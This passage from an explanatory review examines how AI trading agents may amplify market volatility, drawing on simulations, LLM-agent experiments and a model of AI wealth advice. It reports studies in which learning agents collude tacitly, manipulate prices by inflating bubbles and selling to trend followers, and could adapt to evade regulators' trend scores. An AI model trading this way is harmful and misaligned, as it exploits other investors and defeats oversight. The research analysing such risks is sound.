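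However, it reveals a problem with the second premise. The game has no price trends, so both kinds of agent respond to fundamentals and would count as fundamentalists. Yet a risk of default that left the average return unchanged caused mass withdrawals by one kind and had almost no effect on the other.

### Planning against trend followers

When agents collude by placing smaller orders, the price reflects news too slowly. More worryingly, agents might learn to exaggerate the price's response to news. Hall warned in 2024 that trading networks could learn the value of amplifying an outside shock, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024).

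Goldstein describes simulations in which he, Dou and Ji gave Q-learning speculators a planning component that anticipates how today's trades will change the market tomorrow. The speculators learned to push the price beyond its fundamental value, let trend followers push it further, and then sell.

Suppose good news raises the value of the water company's shares from £100 to £102. On Monday, the speculators buy together and push the price to £104, paying £102 on average. On Tuesday, trend followers see the rise and buy, pushing the price to £107. The speculators begin selling to them. On Wednesday, the speculators sell the rest and the price falls back to £102. If they sold at an average of £105, they made £3 a share, much of it from the trend followers.

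The scheme is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the abstract of a talk by Dou, gives two reasons. By Tuesday, each speculator would do best to sell before the others, so the plan may collapse. And if one sells too early for a large bubble to form, the others can do little to punish that speculator. The agents overcame both obstacles with a more elaborate price-trigger strategy, again without communicating.

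The strategy became destabilising when trend following was strong. In Franke and Westerhoff's fitted market, chartists follow trends so weakly that speculators would have almost nothing to exploit. The danger would be greater in a market full of LLM agents like those in Ouyang and Sui's experiment. Those agents expected a substantial part of each price rise to be repeated over the next ten periods. Nobody seems to have tested planning agents against LLM trend followers.

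An agent might also discover how to manipulate prices by itself. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) examines trades that begin and end with the same holdings but profit from moving the price in between. It concludes that learning algorithms can find such trades and don't distinguish the profit from any other.

Profit-seeking agents may also join a trend that others started. In Aldridge's model, some traders always follow the last price move, and profit-seeking agents choose whether to trade in the same direction, trade against them or stay out. Trading against them always loses money, while trading in the same direction becomes more profitable as more agents do it. Participation therefore depends on how many agents follow the trend at the start. In one simulation, their share fell to 0.9% from a starting level of 15%, but rose to 98% from a starting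 level of 40%. With full participation, the average run of falling prices lasted 3.59 periods instead of 2.62.

The same agents, with the same objective, thus became trend followers in one case and stopped trading in the other. This result depends on the assumption that there is no outside value for the share price to return to. If agents had a reliable estimate of the share's value, as Franke and Westerhoff's fundamentalists do, some could profit by betting that the price would return to it.

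### Three trained types in crypto markets

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, October 2026) kept the agents' types fixed but let the agents learn how to trade. It defined each type by its reward. All the agents earned rewards for profit relative to volatility, with deductions for trading costs and for holding the asset during a crash. The *arbitrageur* received extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading. The *manipulator* received a bonus for every change in its position, and its reward gave most weight to the short term. The *herd-follower* received a bonus for holding the asset after its price had risen.

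Aldridge and colleagues trained the agents on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, ETC and SUI, from March 2024 to February 2026. Each agent could hold no position, a half position or a full one. Herd-followers lost more than 2% in an hour more often than the other agents did, but their bad spells were short. Manipulators had the fewest bad spells, but theirs lasted the longest. Arbitrageurs had the most stable risk-adjusted returns where they traded, although their returns were more volatile than the other agents'.

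These results measure the agents' own profits, not their effect on the market. Each agent trained separately on past prices, which its orders couldn't change. The manipulator therefore couldn't influence prices or other agents. The herd-follower had no other agents to copy, so it was what models of human traders call a chartist.

Some of the findings also follow from the design. Aldridge's later paper proves that a herd-follower reacting to the latest price move can't have a bad spell longer than two periods, because it sells half a position after each fall. The trained agents used trends over 4 and 24 hours, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them, but selling in large steps would shorten their bad spells too.

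The evidence is also thin. The results cover about 1,750 hours per currency, and Aldridge and colleagues judged them partly by looking at charts. They report one training run per configuration, though their methods section mentions five. Two of the arbitrageurs learned never to hold anything. The study is useful mainly for showing that different rewards can lead to different trading patterns, and the researchers present it as a pilot.

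### Two scales instead of two kinds

Franke and Westerhoff have a good defence against these objections, because "fundamentalist" and "chartist" can describe behaviour instead of minds. An order affects the price in the same way whether it came from a fixed rule, a neural network or a hunch. We can then score any trader's orders separately for their response to mispricing and their response to recent returns. Human traders also mix the two strategies, and the model treats them as two groups only for simplicity.

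Suppose a fund lets an adaptive agent trade the water company's shares, and tests a copy of it on 2 March and again on 1 June, after three months of strong price trends. Each test presents two invented situations that differ in only one respect from a share that is fairly priced and didn't move yesterday:

| | 2 March | 1 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order when the price is 4% below value | Buy 80 shares | Buy 20 shares |
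| Order when the price rose 3% yesterday | Buy 15 shares | Buy 60 shares |
| Mispricing score (shares per 1%) | 20 | 5 |
| Trend score (shares per 1%) | 5 | 20 |

On a scale where a pure fundamentalist scores 25 and 0 and a pure chartist scores 0 and 25, the agent went from 80% fundamentalist in March to 80% chartist in June. The scores also predict how it would trade in a new situation. Suppose the price is 4% above value after rising 3% yesterday. In March, the agent would sell 80 shares because of the mispricing and buy 15 because of the trend, for a net sale of 65. In June, it would sell 20 and buy 60, for a net purchase of 40. The effect on demand is the same as if many traders had switched from fundamentalist to chartist, even though no trader has switched between two fixed types.

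Aldridge and colleagues similarly propose applying their trained agents to public market data to estimate how intensely each type is trading at a given time.

The two scores leave out noise, the part of Franke and Westerhoff's model that matters most for volatility. If the market went from 80% fundamentalist to 80% chartist, the fitted model's daily volatility would rise from 0.73% to 1.49%, almost entirely because chartists are noisier. But an AI agent's trend score may rise without the rest of its trading becoming noisier. Researchers using the scores would therefore also have to measure how much of each agent's orders the scores don't account for, and how closely those unexplained parts move together across agents.

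The scores can't be worked out from price volatility either. Aldridge shows that a market of trend followers can be exactly as volatile as a market of traders who bet against the last move. In her example, spells of falling prices last 6.3 periods on average in the trend followers' market and 1.2 in the other. The order of returns can therefore show whether a market leans towards following trends or betting against them, but scoring a particular agent would require tests like the fund's or records of actual orders.

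### What two scores can't describe

The two scales don't work for manipulators, because a manipulator's orders depend on its plan. On Monday, the speculators in the earlier example kept buying after the price had risen past the shares' value of £102, so they looked like chartists. On Tuesday, they sold while the price was even further above value and still rising, so they looked like fundamentalists. In Franke and Westerhoff's model, a move from chartism to fundamentalism calms the market, but here the price fell by £5 just after the move.

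Adding the speculators' own holdings as a third score would help, since they sell once they have bought enough. But they would also behave differently if there were fewer trend followers to exploit, and no set of scores from past trading would show how. Colluding agents raise the same problem, because an agent that holds back looks like a weak fundamentalist until a large price move triggers a period of aggressive trading.

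The scores may also stop being valid once people act on them. Suppose an exchange slows the orders of any agent with a trend score above 15. An agent that learns from its profits might then respond less to past returns and more to trading volume, which often rises during a trend. Its score would fall even though it traded much as before. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past behaviour can break down when policy changes, because people adjust to it.

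The same could happen to the switching rule. In the fitted model, a chartist majority can't last once the price passes about £115. Agents that had learned this would trade before the price got there, and the threshold would move. LLM agents may not need to learn it from the market, because their training data probably include papers on these models.

Human traders also learn and adapt, yet one set of coefficients gave an acceptable fit to 27 years of their trading. But a firm can retrain an AI agent overnight, so coefficients estimated from its trading might be out of date within weeks.

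## Evidence on market-wide swings and on what dampens them

If the four premises hold, volatility should rise and fall with the mix of traders, and returns should have fat tails. Most experiments on AI traders don't test these predictions, because they measure orders, profits or the gap between price and value. A few studies of simulated markets measure the distribution of returns, and some find fat tails, but there is little sign that strategy switching causes them.

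### Fat tails among simulated investors

*TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated trading from June to November 2023 by 100 investors modelled on real users of Xueqiu, a Chinese social network for investors. GPT-4o made each investor's decisions. The investors traded ten share indexes, read real news from those months, and saw forum posts by investors who had made similar trades. Their orders set the prices. Returns had fat tails, and large price moves clustered in time.

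*AI Agent Observability in Finance* links these results to runs of up to 1,000 investors, but Yang and colleagues reported them only for the market of 100. For the larger market, they reported how closely its index followed the real one. It is still unknown whether the fat tails would persist in a larger market.

Strategy switching can't explain the market-wide swings, because the prompts fixed each investor's strategy. GPT-4o rated the investors' rationality, and the top 40% became fundamentalists while the rest became chartists. In Franke and Westerhoff's model, a fixed mix of the two gives constant volatility and nearly normal returns. Gains and losses could still have moved money between the groups, but probably not much in five months.

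The market also had effectively fewer than 100 independent investors, because wealth was unequal. The ten most rational investors each started with ten times as much money as each of the others, so together they held just over half of the total. Even if all 100 had decided independently and placed orders in proportion to their wealth, their combined orders would have been as noisy as those of 33 equally wealthy investors.

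Social influence is a more plausible cause, but the experiments didn't isolate it. In one test, Yang and colleagues replaced real news with alarming rumours, such as one that a large shipping company was about to declare bankruptcy, and sent them to the best-connected investors. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.50 to 1.00, and prices fell sharply. Some of the selling probably spread through the forum, but to measure how much, they would have needed another run with the same rumours and no forum.

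The news itself is another possible cause, since investors who respond to it in the same way can pass its fat tails on to returns. The record also covers only five months, or about 100 trading days, so the most extreme 5% of an index's daily returns come from just five days.

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) tested whether the investors' behaviour was enough to produce fat tails. Itkin asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek for trading decisions based on the recent trend, what other investors were doing, and the investor's own profit or loss. He then fitted a simple trading rule to the answers. Both models followed trends, copied their peers and sold after gains. This is clearer evidence of imitation than in most of the experiments described earlier, though the models copied trades rather than strategies.

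Yet when Itkin put these traders in a simple market with moderate price impact, returns were nearly normal. With greater impact, the same traders produced a kurtosis above 10, because their reactions to each price move were strong enough to reinforce it. So the traders' behaviour alone didn't determine whether the market had fat tails. Itkin's rule leaves out the news and the forum posts, so it can't show what happened in Yang and colleagues' market, but it shows how much can depend on the price rule in the first premise.

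A market may also have fat tails without any language models trading in it. Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, simulated 1,000 rule-based traders, each with a fixed blend of fundamentalism, trend following and noise. The kurtosis of one-minute returns was 5.1, compared with 7.9 for a group of heavily traded Japanese shares. (A normal distribution probably scores zero on their scale.) When they let Llama 3.1 choose whether to buy or sell for one to five of the traders, kurtosis ranged from 5.2 to 8.0 with no steady trend. Fat tails in a market of AI agents are therefore weak evidence about AI unless researchers compare that market with the same one run on simple rules.

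The results may also depend on the language model. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, ran an adapted version of TwinMarket with a small model, Qwen3-8B, over 117 trading days in 2025. The simulated daily returns had a correlation of only 0.20 with real ones, and their standard deviation differed from that of real returns by almost one percentage point. The model, the shares and the period all differed from those in the original study, so this wasn't an exact replication.

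### A model of AI wealth advice

The most detailed study of market-wide selling by AI agents is about savings, and doesn't attempt to explain fat tails. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, modelled apps in which an agent manages each client's portfolio. The agents follow rules and aren't language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models to decide how similar their views should be. On each simulated day, an agent goes through four steps:

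1. It forms a view of each of 20 shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part is specific to the agent's provider, and part is specific to the client. The agent also expects recent returns to continue.
2. If the client opens the app, it turns its views into a new target portfolio. Clients open the app more often after large market moves.
3. It checks the portfolio's risk. Half the agents hold fewer shares when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve their holdings after the client has lost 15% from the portfolio's peak.
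4. It trades at once. The price moves with the square root of the orders that the market hasn't yet absorbed, so four times the orders move it twice as far.

Kohli drew the underlying returns in blocks of about 20 days from the real returns of 20 large US shares between 1990 and 2022. The simulated market therefore has fat tails and volatility clusters before the agents do anything.

Kohli first calculated how many independent decision-makers the agents amount to when there are very many clients:

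Effective number = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the client-specific share of the variation in views, ρ (rho) is the share of the rest that is common to all providers, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. One provider had 80.5% of chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H 0.66. Kohli took ρ = 0.48 from Ross and colleagues' study of correlated trading models and assumed h = 0.4. These values give an effective number of 2.0. An unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise it only to 3.5.

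The assumption about h matters more than the number of providers. If 80% of the variation in views were client-specific, the effective number would be 6.1 even with today's dominant provider.

Kohli's main measure is tail loss, the five-day fall caused by the agents' own trading that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. The tail loss was 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market, 1.41% when they held 5%, and 2.16% when they held 15%. It was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates. It didn't rise when more clients used the same AI provider.

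The agents hardly changed the overall statistics of returns. In a ten-year simulation, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market, while excess kurtosis fell from 8.5 to 7.6. Kohli found that agents can deepen particular sell-offs, but they did not fatten the tails of returns as a whole.

### Why the agents sell together

The risk rules cause most of the market-wide selling. Suppose a cautious client has 30% of their savings in shares and a bold one has 90%. Kohli set each client's volatility target by multiplying 20% a year by the fraction of their savings in shares, which gives 6% for the cautious client and 18% for the bold one. Because a portfolio's volatility also rises roughly in proportion to that fraction, both portfolios reach their targets when the market's volatility is about 20%. If it doubles to 40%, both clients' agents sell about half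 the shares they hold.

If agents hold 5% of the market and half of them follow this rule, that half has to sell 1.25% of all shares, about three days' normal trading volume. They sell together because Kohli gave them nearly the same trigger.

This is a shared response rather than herding, because the agents don't see one another's choices. They also react little to one another's effect on the price. Kohli estimated this feedback in a harsher version of the model, where every agent had a risk rule and price impact was proportional to orders. In that version, an initial 1% fall would grow to only about 1.06%. But the estimate uses day-to-day reactions, so it may miss slower feedback through measured volatility.

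The square-root relationship between adoption and tail losses also comes largely from an assumption, because Kohli's price rule already contains a square root. In the harsher version, where price impact is proportional, raising the agents' market share from 5% to 20% more than tripled the tail loss, from 3.1% to 10.5%. Franke and Westerhoff's price rule is also proportional. Adoption would be much more dangerous if real price impact in a crisis were closer to proportional.

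The finding that the number of providers makes no difference depends even more on the design. The agents' views are mostly about which shares are better than others, so they move money between shares instead of out of the market. Kohli also made one provider's agents too pessimistic for five days. The market fell 1.05% at its worst when that provider served 80% of clients, but only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When all providers made the same mistake, concentration hardly mattered.

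The model also separates an agent's views from its risk rule, so changing the provider can't change when the agent cuts risk. Real language models may themselves decide when to cut risk, and the ones Wang and Saxena tested differed in how readily they sold after a fall. For agents like these, using more providers would also vary the risk rules and might reduce market-wide selling.

Other investors are largely passive in the model. Kohli acknowledges that traders who anticipate the agents' sales could steady the market by buying the cheap shares or worsen the fall by selling before the agents do. In one test, market makers' retreat under stress could double price impact, which made the tail loss 2.5%. When Kohli allowed impact to triple, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

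### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested each remedy on simulated markets with the same clients, views and underlying returns. Agents held 5% of the market in these tests. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Change in tail loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant one | 0% (± 5) |
| More client-specific views (h = 0.8) | +6% (± 3) |
| Agents spread each trade over five days | −24% (± 6) |
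| A cap on agents' orders on days of heavy one-sided trading | −35% (± 4) |
| Varied risk limits | −52% (± 6) |
| Spread trades, capped orders and varied limits together | −63% (± 4) |

The cap, which Kohli calls a *participation breaker*, takes effect when the agents' net orders exceed 20% of normal daily volume, and limits them to 10%. Used alone, it acted on 15% of days, which would be a considerable restriction. Combined with the other two remedies, it acted on only 0.7% of days, because they had already reduced the one-sided orders. Clients didn't measurably lose from the combination.

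Adding random noise to each agent's views did not help. At the highest noise setting, the tail loss rose by 12%, and agents traded so much that their clients were worse off by the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year.

The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the limits across agents cut the tail loss by 65%, and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit instead, spreading trades cut the tail loss by 34%, but varying the limits made no clear difference, probably because loss limits already take effect at different times. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% when the market falls by about 17%, but a client with 30% in shares loses that much only if the market falls by half.

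Varied limits may help so much only because Kohli started with nearly identical volatility triggers. If real firms already use different triggers, both the danger and the benefit of varying them further are smaller. The combination cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% in 14 other versions of the model, but none of those versions started with varied limits.

Part of the benefit of slower trading may also come from measuring losses over five days. Spreading trades over ten days cut the tail loss by 36%, but roughly half of a ten-day sale happens outside any five-day period. The price could eventually fall just as far, and the measured loss would still be smaller.

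### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli also replayed the real returns of several crises and added the agents' trading. In 2020, an equally weighted index of the 20 shares fell 39.7% from its peak. In the replay with agents holding 10% of the market, the index fell a further 8.6 percentage points. Combining the three remedies reduced this additional fall to 2.5 points, but the margin of error was 2.6 points.

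Agents did the most damage in fast crashes, when many of them had to sell within a few days. In 2008, they instead made the final low 1.5 percentage points shallower, because they had sold early and bought back as volatility subsided, before the market reached its lowest point.

The 2020 figure is best read as the effect of adding new sellers to the market of the time. Real prices in 2020 already reflected sales by funds with volatility targets and by frightened investors. If some of those investors had used agents, the agents' sales would have replaced some of the investors' own, and the total fall might have been smaller than in the replay.

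### Evidence from real markets

In August 2007, many quantitative funds, which choose shares with computer models, suffered large losses at the same time. Kohli cites the episode as a case of funds with similar positions cutting back together. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo used simulated portfolios and trading records to infer that funds had begun unwinding similar portfolios in July, and that some market-making capital was temporarily withdrawn starting on 8 August.

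These funds typically held some shares and bet against others. To close its positions, a fund might have sold the water company's shares and bought back a railway company's shares, which it had borrowed and sold earlier. These orders push the two share prices in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel out in an index. The funds could therefore suffer severe losses without a comparable fall in the whole market.

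Kohli's model has the same kind of crowding. When agents traded more boldly on their views, extreme five-day moves in individual shares relative to the market grew from 3.3% to 4.5%, while the market-wide tail loss stayed at about 1.9%. More client-specific views reduced the relative moves by 10% to 15%, but more providers reduced them by only 1% to 5%. A regulator that watched only index volatility could miss this crowding.

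The ChatGPT outages described earlier come closest to an experiment on a shared model in a real market, but there were far too few to show whether the model makes extreme returns more common.

Researchers could measure how often live AI traders take the same side. One standard measure, by the economists Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, takes the difference between the proportion of a stock's traders who are buying and the average proportion across all stocks, then subtracts the difference that chance alone would produce. Suppose 80 of the 100 agents that trade the water company's shares are buying, and the average across all stocks is 50%. The difference is 30 percentage points. Chance would produce about 4 of those, so the score is about 26.

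*AI Agent Observability in Finance*, published in November 2026, found no study that applies this measure to live trading by AI agents. It suggests public contests as a source of data, because outsiders can verify some of their trades on a blockchain. In one contest, Alpha Arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. But with only six traders, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 16 points. Also, either imitation or a common response could produce a high score, so a high score wouldn't show whether the third premise is true.

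### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are preparing a more controlled comparison. Their *Project Logos* will compare the portfolios that LLM agents and rule-based asset managers choose under the same conditions. The researchers want to know how LLM agents interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less correlated.

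BIS described the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results. Including rule-based managers is valuable because Hashimoto and colleagues' market had fat tails even without AI. But to explain correlated decisions, the researchers would also have to vary the agents' models, information and risk limits separately. To show whether those decisions make a market more volatile, they would need a market in which the agents' orders move prices.

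### What each remedy would change

In Franke and Westerhoff's model, the remedies act on different parts of the mechanism:

| Remedy | Part of the model it would change |
| --- | --- |
| Trading halt | Stops excess demand for a while, and may give price impact time to recover |
| Cap on agents' orders | Limits excess demand |
| Trades spread over several days | Spreads excess demand over time |
| Varied risk limits | Makes traders' orders less correlated |
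| Varied information | Makes the errors within each group less correlated |
| More AI providers | Makes errors less correlated if the models differ, and limits how far one update can shift the majority index |
| Hiding agents' choices from one another | Weakens the herding term |

**Trading halts** don't change the traders' strategies. If the agents come back with the same orders and price impact hasn't changed, a halt only delays the fall. A halt can help if market makers return in the meantime, or if the agents receive news that changes their orders. The fitted model is a poor guide to how often halts would be needed. US exchanges stop trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. That happened four times in March 2020, but in the model it would happen about once in 90 years even if every trader were a chartist.

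Spreading trades over several days has a similar limitation, because splitting an order doesn't change its total effect on the price under Franke and Westerhoff's price rule. The benefit of spreading trades in Kohli's model depends on the market absorbing each sale before the next ones arrive.

**Varied risk limits** reduce the number of agents that sell at once, but make small sell-offs more common. Suppose 50 funds each sell £1 million of the water company's shares when volatility reaches their limit. If every limit is 20%, all 50 sell when volatility rises to 21%. If the limits are spread evenly between 15% and 25%, about 30 sell. But if volatility peaks at 19%, about 20 funds sell with the varied limits and none with the uniform limit.

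Firms would probably have to put these limits in software, because a prompt isn't reliable enough. Cao and colleagues gave agents five increasingly cautious descriptions of their attitude to risk. In five of six tests, the agents placed larger orders after at least one change to a more cautious description. In one case, the average order rose from 0.26% to 2.10% of the agent's wealth. A numerical setting outside the language model reduced the orders at every step.

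**Varied information** affects the fourth premise, that noise doesn't average out in a large market. In Song's experiment, agents with different documents acted much less alike, which would make a large market less noisy. Kohli found no such benefit from more client-specific views, but those views were mainly about which shares to prefer. Varied information is more likely to help when a shared document would make agents sell shares across the whole market.

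Giving agents varied information also costs more. In Cao and colleagues' tests, 500 agents that each interpreted the news separately used about 70 times as much text processing as a system that interpreted it once for each type of investor. A firm with thousands of clients could save a lot of money by sharing one interpretation among them, but its agents would then be more likely to trade alike.
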